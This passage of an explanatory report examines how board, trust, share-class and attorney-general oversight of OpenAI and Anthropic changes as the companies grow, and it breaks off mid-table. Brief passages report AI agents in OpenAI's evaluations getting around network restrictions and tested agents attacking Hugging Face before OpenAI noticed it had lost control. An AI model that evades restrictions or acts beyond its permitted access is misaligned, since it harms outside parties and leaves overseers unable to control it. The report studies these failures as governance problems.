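# How internal accountability of AI developers changes as they grow in scale and revenue

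## What internal accountability means and how fast AI developers have grown

Internal accountability is the arrangements within a company that require its leaders to explain their decisions to someone who can question them, block their decisions or punish them. In most companies, this is the job of a board of directors. Some AI developers have added less common bodies, such as a nonprofit parent or a trust that elects directors, because their founders worried that commercial pressure would lead a company to build a dangerous technology carelessly.

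OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, were both small when they adopted such arrangements. Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures in the Mint article *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A board that could oversee a small laboratory may be unable to oversee a company of that size, though the company's size may also bring in overseers that the laboratory never had.

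### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is much narrower than the loose everyday meaning, which is often just good behaviour. Bovens had ministers and European agencies in mind, but the definition also applies to companies with little adjustment, with the chief executive as the actor and usually the board as the forum.

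Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since reporting and debating might seem enough. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because this distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequence can be a fine, a resignation, bad publicity or a veto over the decision, and the forum need not impose it alone. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to act.

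By this standard, much of what developers offer as accountability does not qualify. Publishing a report on a model's risks is a form of transparency, which helps a forum if there is one, but no particular person has to read the report and respond. When a company consults the public before writing a policy, it is inviting participation. Both may be worth doing, but neither makes a leader answer to anyone who can pass judgement.

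Bovens also treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, which is a problem for AI because some decisions, such as making a model's files public, cannot be undone. Bovens partly addresses this by noting that people who expect to be judged harshly tend to adjust their plans beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) requires more. It defines control as a capacity that identifiable people hold to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while stopping can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use it. The institutional question is whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to order a shutdown, which is separate from whether engineers can technically carry it out.

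Rosenbacke and colleagues turn this into three questions for any developer to answer in public. Who inside the company can refuse, and who answers for the decision to go ahead? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens once AI systems build their successors faster than anyone can check them? The authors accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the remedy, although the questions do not depend on it.

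### Which forums count as internal

Bovens uses the phrase "internal accountability" for staff who answer to their superiors. With AI developers, the concern is instead how leaders answer to those who can hold them to account. Inside the company, this is mainly the board, which can normally dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects directors. A safety committee reviews the risks of new models, and internal auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. In a well-run firm, the auditors report directly to the board rather than through managers. Staff can also hold leaders to account, though less formally. They can question a decision, refuse to work on it or resign, but they rarely have a formal vote.

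Courts, regulators and journalists are external forums. They can punish more harshly than most boards, but they usually learn of a decision after it has taken effect. Internal and external forums should be counted separately because one can take over from the other as a company grows, and a combined count would not show that change.

The line between internal and external accountability is not always clear. Shareholders use an internal power when they vote and an external one when they sell. Outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises are harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues object to a similar plan at Anthropic. They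 point out that bank supervisors also work inside the firms they oversee, but the banks do not pay them, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. In their view, an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish is an auditor rather than a supervisor.

### Four tests

Taken together, Bovens and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest four tests for any of these bodies:

1. Does the forum get the information it needs, early enough to act on it?
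2. Is it independent of the people it judges?
3. Can it stop a decision or remove a leader?
4. Has it ever done so?

The information test is harder to pass than it looks. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that relied on those engineers would have been unlikely to know sooner.

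A forum's independence depends in practice on who appoints its members, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The power to stop a decision is the strongest form of what Bovens calls "consequences". A company's charter often shows whether a forum has this power, but it is poor evidence that the forum uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

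That last test needs care, because a board that has never removed anyone may be weak, or it may be so clearly willing to act that no executive provokes it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the number of stops should not be treated as a score. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge, but companies seldom publish those. It also matters who did the stopping. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. If nobody could have forced executives to do this, it was voluntary restraint rather than accountability.

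*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI against Bovens's conditions and two more, an independent forum and a record of enforcement. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI in medical devices as strong on accountability. The agency reviews devices before sale, holds advisory committee meetings and can withdraw a product's authorisation. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest that a regime can meet these conditions.

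### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations, duties and shares

How a body scores on these tests depends partly on the legal form of the company around it.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can sell things and earn a surplus, but it cannot pay the surplus out to investors, and its directors must use its assets for a stated purpose. In the United States, a state attorney general, rather than a shareholder, can go to court if they fail to do so. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still oversees its business. Such a foundation can serve as a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them for the sake of the company's stated mission.

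A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". The law does not rank these interests, so directors who put safety before profit have legal cover, but directors who put profit first can often claim to have weighed both. Under Delaware law, which large American companies usually choose, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance, so the public cannot enforce it despite being the intended beneficiary.

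Fiduciary duty is the obligation of directors to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they may not enrich themselves at the company's expense. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit owe it to the organization's purpose. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so courts are more likely to hold directors liable for self-dealing than for acting too quickly.

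Share classes let a company separate votes from ownership. Public buyers of Anthropic's Class A stock get one vote per share, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). A single Class F share, which the seven founders direct by majority vote, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. It is an extreme case of a supervoting share, which carries far more votes than its portion of the company's value. The newsletter thezvi describes other classes, including nonvoting Class N shares, some of which Google and Amazon hold.

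An arrangement like this directly affects independence, because founders who run the company and also control most votes are both the actor and part of the forum. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic argues in favour that reducing the risks of AI requires control in fewer hands. That makes sense if the main danger comes from impatient investors, but concentrated control helps much less if the founders are mistaken.

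### The growth figures

AI developers can grow in revenue, capital raised, headcount or model capabilities, and these have grown at different rates. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, as Rai noted in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because most come from the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not listed its shares. Its revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from documents that a journalist obtained and Jacobs summarised in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. An unnamed source gave the quarterly figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The most recent numbers are in the Hindustan Times'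 *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and the headcount is in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion | Daily Sabah; Jacobs |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion | Daily Sabah; Jacobs |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | $10 billion | The Straits Times |
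| Latest longer measure | over $33 billion, January to September 2026 | $50 billion a year, annualized, end of November 2026 | Mint; Hindustan Times |
| Headcount | about 5,300, September 2026 | 4,500 in March 2026; 8,000 planned for the end of the year | thezvi; The Indian Express |
| Earlier valuation | $965 billion, last private round before listing | $852 billion, March 2026 | Los Angeles Times; Jacobs |
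| Latest valuation | $1.4 trillion, target for the November 2026 listing | $1.25 trillion, latest round, late 2026 | The Straits Times; Hindustan Times |

By early December 2026 Anthropic's shares traded 45% above their listing price, so the target in the table is already out of date.

The two revenue columns are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Annualized figures need even more caution, because they project recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue for 2025 above $20 billion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*, but the company's actual revenue that year was $13.07 billion.

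### Why growth may pull in different directions

Revenue can make a company's leaders less dependent on investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on nearly $17 billion of revenue, while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Leaders of a company in Anthropic's position can more easily refuse investors, whether those investors want looser or stricter safety rules. But a company that relies on revenue depends on its customers, who may leave if the next model is late.

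AI developers still need capital after they have revenue. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus. It also had $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors who put in this much money are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. They also count investors among the few people who could insist on answers, and investors may play both roles. When OpenAI's sales fell nearly 20% short of its internal outlook in late 2026, investors grew worried about its finances. Investors are a forum in Bovens's sense, but they ask mostly about money.

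The capability of AI models also affects accountability. Rost argues that overseers must be able to evaluate for themselves what they oversee, and that this becomes harder as the gap in ability widens. Directors who cannot follow the evidence about a model have to take the word of the people they are meant to judge. The evidence for a general pattern is thin so far. Rost has six cases, and those with the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the effects of capability and weak institutions cannot be separated. More capable models also give a board better reasons to step in. A board might well delay a system that can break into other companies' computers, even if it had no cause to delay a chatbot.

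Size also complicates accountability. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it, and some of those responsible have left before anyone sees the result. The related problem of "many eyes" arises when one organisation answers to several forums that each judge it by different criteria. An AI developer that grows from a few hundred people to several thousand and then sells shares to the public is likely to face both problems.

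Growth could strengthen AI developers' internal accountability if boards and committees learn more, depend less on the chief executive and use their powers more often. It could weaken accountability if these bodies keep their names and charters but founders' votes, investors' money or the pace of work leaves them little to decide. It could also change whom leaders answer to, with less accountability to people who guard the mission and more to fund managers, large customers and securities lawyers, who ask sharper questions about a narrower range of issues. Accountability could improve in some respects and weaken in others, for example if a board receives far better information than it did in 2023 but has less power to act on it.

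## How the need for capital reshaped control of OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors. Ten years later, the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the business it had built, and Microsoft owned slightly more. The change came through several similar rounds of fundraising. New models cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI turned to investors, who could ask for more at each round because OpenAI had more to lose if it ran out of money. OpenAI then rewrote the rules on who received its profits and who controlled it.

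Investors did not always get what they wanted. They had no vote when the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business after two state attorneys general pressed it to do so.

### The theory of amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it could make more profit by polluting. Many small shareholders might prefer a clean company, but none of them decides the outcome alone, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Drift can also happen without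 a bidder, because many directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise share value.

The usual remedies take power away from shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used such remedies against the wrong people. A private AI company has no scattered shareholders and faces no hostile bids, but it has what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", suppliers and staff who are very hard to replace and who also own claims on its future profits. The main example is Microsoft, which was OpenAI's investor, computing supplier and business partner. Employees' shares gave them a similar motive. An ordinary supplier wants a stable customer that pays its bills, but a supplier that also owns equity gains from riskier strategies and can threaten to stop supplying.

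If equity is the problem, a company could borrow instead. The chapter discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash. The chapter concedes, however, that there may not be many lenders who would accept such terms.

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, had made an earlier version of the argument that puts more weight on investors. He wrote in 2024 that AI companies need so much money that investors are unlikely to provide it without some control over strategy. His December 2023 article, which Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell, argues that even if founders wrote a perfect contract barring the pursuit of profit, investors would prefer a competitor with vaguer rules, so strict companies would struggle to raise money. *Avoiding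 AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (Board Agenda, 2023) reports that Tallarita advises trying to make safety profitable, because no one has yet designed a structure that reliably keeps the profit motive out.

These arguments are hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a company still keeping to its mission hasn't drifted yet. But they lead to different predictions. If investors drive the change, the rules should loosen when OpenAI raises money. If superstakeholders drive it, the pressure should appear when a supplier or the staff threaten to leave, even if investors have no votes.

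### From donations to capped profits

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over its first years. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of the organisation, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

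In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). The subsidiary employed around 100 people and expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The rules on control were strict. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake at any one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only members without a stake could vote. Every investor and employee signed a document accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. But the arrangement also had weak points, because three of the eight directors were employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and another director, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable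 foundation that had invested.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with the nonprofit's original aim of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, was describing the $1 billion as very small compared with what OpenAI would need. By 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion but still had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

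OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that it had fallen to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post. A lower cap would have left more for the nonprofit, which counts against the idea that every funding round weakens the mission. Musk's lawyers later claimed that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had removed the caps. The Harvard chapter, published two years after that deal, still describes Microsoft as bound by a cap, and no court has settled the question.

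### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had clear authority to do so. Neither Microsoft nor the other investors could vote on the decision, and employees had no formal say in who ran the company.

Microsoft and the staff could, however, take away what OpenAI needed to operate. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Employees threatened in a letter to quit en masse, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Employees had reason to worry about their shares, because outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

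Tallarita compared Microsoft's readiness to hire Altman and his colleagues to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The nonprofit's rules applied to a legal entity, but the people who knew how to build the models could leave to work somewhere without such rules. If the directors had held firm, they might have controlled very little.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust. Tallarita (2024) had earlier described the episode as safety losing to profit. The review's finding weakens the episode as evidence about safety, but it does little to restore confidence in the board's power. Directors who cannot dismiss a chief executive they distrust would probably also fail to dismiss one over a disputed test result.

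The Harvard chapter acknowledges that it is speculating when it suggests that the directors, who had no shareholders and were far from daily operations, misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. If so, the board failed partly because it lacked information, and a board with better contacts inside the company might have prepared its case before acting.

### The 2024 funding round and the recapitalization

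In late 2024, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it converted to a more conventional for-profit company without caps on returns, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explained in The Conversation in February 2026. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment, so a large debt would have been a serious burden for a company losing billions of dollars a year. This round is better evidence for Tallarita's view than the events of 2023, because the investors wrote the condition into the deal and nobody has to guess at their motives.

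OpenAI's initial plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024 after hearing of the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. This is the department's account of its own success, but it is consistent with the order of events.

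The recapitalization in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

Replacing the cap with ordinary shares changed what the Foundation stood to gain. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with an average cap of 20 times, so that they could receive at most $200 billion:

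- If the business eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $800 billion under the cap but $260 billion from a 26% stake.
- If it paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $52 billion from the stake.
- The two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit at a payout of about $270 billion.

The figures are only illustrative because the real caps varied between investors, but they show the direction of the trade. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on extraordinary profits, which were the reason for the cap. In return, it does better if the company is moderately successful. It also now benefits from any rise in the company's value, as the investors do.

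OpenAI's stated mission changed over the same period. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, it gave its mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A contributor to The Conversation treats the removal of "safely" as a sign that profit now comes first.

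The new wording of the mission is almost the same as a sentence OpenAI used in 2019 when it announced the capped-profit company, but that announcement added that OpenAI would mainly try to build safe systems. Omitting safety from the mission could still matter in a dispute, because the 2025 agreement requires directors to judge safety questions by the mission alone, and the omission leaves them with less guidance.

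### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. A contributor to The Conversation writes that a 26% stake means the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses a share of the stock with votes for directors. "Sole" covers only appointments, so the memorandum leaves open whether others might share the power to remove directors.

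The company also needs the Foundation's approval to be sold, change its mission or issue new stock that could vote on directors. The Foundation could give up all these powers if its own board decided to surrender its Class N stock.

On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary public benefit corporation law only requires directors to balance the two. Some decisions, such as when to launch a product or how much computing to reserve for testing, affect both safety and revenue. The directors presumably have to decide whether such a decision counts as a safety matter before the rule binds them.

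The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the memorandum requires a contract that gives it an effective right of approval. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives cannot bypass it by setting lenient thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

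California also obtained some access for itself. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or any material loss of its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum contains no express veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

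### How the new arrangement does on the four tests

Kolter has better access than the directors had in 2023, when they seem to have known little about the mood inside the company. But executives can tell a committee only what they know themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed that November.

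Bonta also seems dissatisfied with the information OpenAI gave him. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and dealt constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

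The weakest point in the Foundation's oversight of the company is its lack of independence. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Most of the Foundation's directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions when they review the company's.

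The memorandum required only one separate director besides Kolter, within a year. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. He can observe the company's board but has no vote there. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. Two months earlier, the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets this as preparation for selling shares to the public. The bankers may ask better financial questions than their predecessors, but they also add to the number of directors who have to serve both the mission and the shareholders.

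Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors also have outside financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent.

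Overlapping boards have some merit. Research on foundation-owned firms, summarised in the Harvard chapter, suggests that these firms do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners of the business. But it also suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from dominating the managers' decisions. Directors who serve on both boards are less likely to misjudge the company, as their predecessors did in 2023, but more likely to adopt its point of view.

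The Foundation can replace the company's board, and the committee can stop a release even when the chief executive, who normally has the final word, wants to go ahead. These are considerable powers, but they are legal powers, as the old board's were. Nothing in the memorandum prevents staff from leaving together or a supplier from withdrawing its computing power.

It is difficult to establish whether anyone has used the new powers because, as Aprill points out, OpenAI does not have to publish much about how it governs itself. OpenAI's delay of a model in the autumn of 2026 tested the committee's authority only if the committee ordered it. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports doubts about whether a handful of part-time directors have the resources to do the job. The only clear use of a power to remove anyone is still the dismissal of Altman, which lasted less than a week.

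### What Musk's lawsuit decided

A state attorney general normally holds a nonprofit's directors to their duties, but Musk tried to do it as a donor. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit business and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

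After a three-week trial in May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions attached.

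Musk had three years to sue over a breach of trust. OpenAI argued that this period had long expired, since he stopped giving directly in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's large investment in 2023. Donors may therefore lose the right to challenge a restructuring if they wait to see how it affects the mission, but they have little harm to point to if they sue at once.

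The trial brought out information that OpenAI had no duty to publish. Brockman disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion, and Toner and McCauley testified about why they had dismissed Altman. Court filings also revealed Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have since asked the US securities regulator to look into his dealings before any stock listing.

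Musk's lawyers promised to appeal but had not yet done so when Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the litigation, appeared some months after the verdict. Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, and the judge had sent the whole dispute to mediation.

### A constraint lost and a constraint gained

Growth weakened the limits OpenAI's founders had set. A nonprofit created to work without regard to financial return now acts as parent to a company in which other people have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and the caps on profit are gone. The need for capital explains most of this change. The founders wanted a for-profit arm before any investor demanded one, and investors in 2024 made it expensive to keep the caps.

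OpenAI's plan to restructure also brought in the officials who preserved the nonprofit's control. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. Months earlier, Tallarita had written that attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. That is probably true of most charities, but OpenAI had become too valuable and well known to ignore. The officials had authority because the founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, and they would not have had the same authority over a company that began with ordinary shareholders.

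The 2025 terms are much stronger than OpenAI's first proposal, and a court can enforce them, unlike a promise in a blog post. They are weaker than the 2019 rules in one important respect, because directors who sit on both boards now form the majority. Critics wanted more, and an article in The Conversation cites the example of Health Net, a Californian health insurer that regulators required to transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation when it converted from a nonprofit in 1992. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

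Public officials have their own reasons to be lenient. California's memorandum opens with OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in the state among the concessions Bonta had won. Investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, later helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

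Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, alleging that a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety led to the attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replies that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that the state has singled it out. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose control of the company Bonta had helped preserve a year before.

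## Anthropic's trust, whose powers were designed to grow

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to begin with little power and gain more as the company grew, whereas OpenAI began with strict limits and loosened them as it grew. In April 2026, the directors chosen by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board, as planned. Later that year, soon after the trust had gained its full powers, the founders gave themselves a majority of the stockholder vote as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which gave them power to rival the trust's.

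### A limit that tightens on a schedule

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justified the plan by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. The general public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model but, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with the company that makes it. Company law gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue directors, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore wanted some directors to be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company.

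The trust does this through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's board had five seats when the company published the plan in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three. Each step would follow the passage of time or a fundraising milestone, and the trust would have its majority within four years in any case. Raising money quickly could therefore give the trust its majority sooner.

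Anthropic gave two reasons for expanding the trust's powers gradually. It said a young company often works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders. It also regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. Anthropic expected them to make sure, for example, that executives had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them before competitors did. The trustees do not run the company, and Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

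Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum author's reading of the company's charter, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one of these steps.

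The plan also included a failsafe, under which a large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats, which would make the trust harder to remove as its power grew. If ending the trust's powers took two-thirds of the votes, stockholders with just over a third could block the change. At a threshold of 85%, just over 15% would be enough.

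### A majority with an empty seat

Trust-appointed directors became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. Anthropic announced the majority that day, along with the trust's appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The deadline for reaching a majority was September 2027, more than a year later.

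By then the board had seven members, and the trust could elect four of them. But on 22 May Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed, stepped down, leaving three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could still elect a majority, but until it filled the seat, Amodei and the other two directors it had not chosen could win most votes if they agreed. Amodei would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on whether to dismiss him, but a tie would have left him in his job.

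The seat was still empty on 7 October.

Observers also disagree about which directors the trust chose. loops infers by elimination that the trust appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, although Anthropic did not say so when he joined. Kingston thinks it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, as a trust appointee. If so, one of the trust's four seats belonged to an executive whom the board is supposed to oversee. The newsletter thezvi also notes that one of the trust's seats is more complicated than the others.

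### The founders' share and the other stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides the company's stock into five classes. The most important addition was Class F, the founders' share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's successive drafts, notes that the first confidential draft had no such share. In that draft the trust controlled the board, and a later amendment gave the founders their majority of the general vote.

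| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No | When Class F ends |
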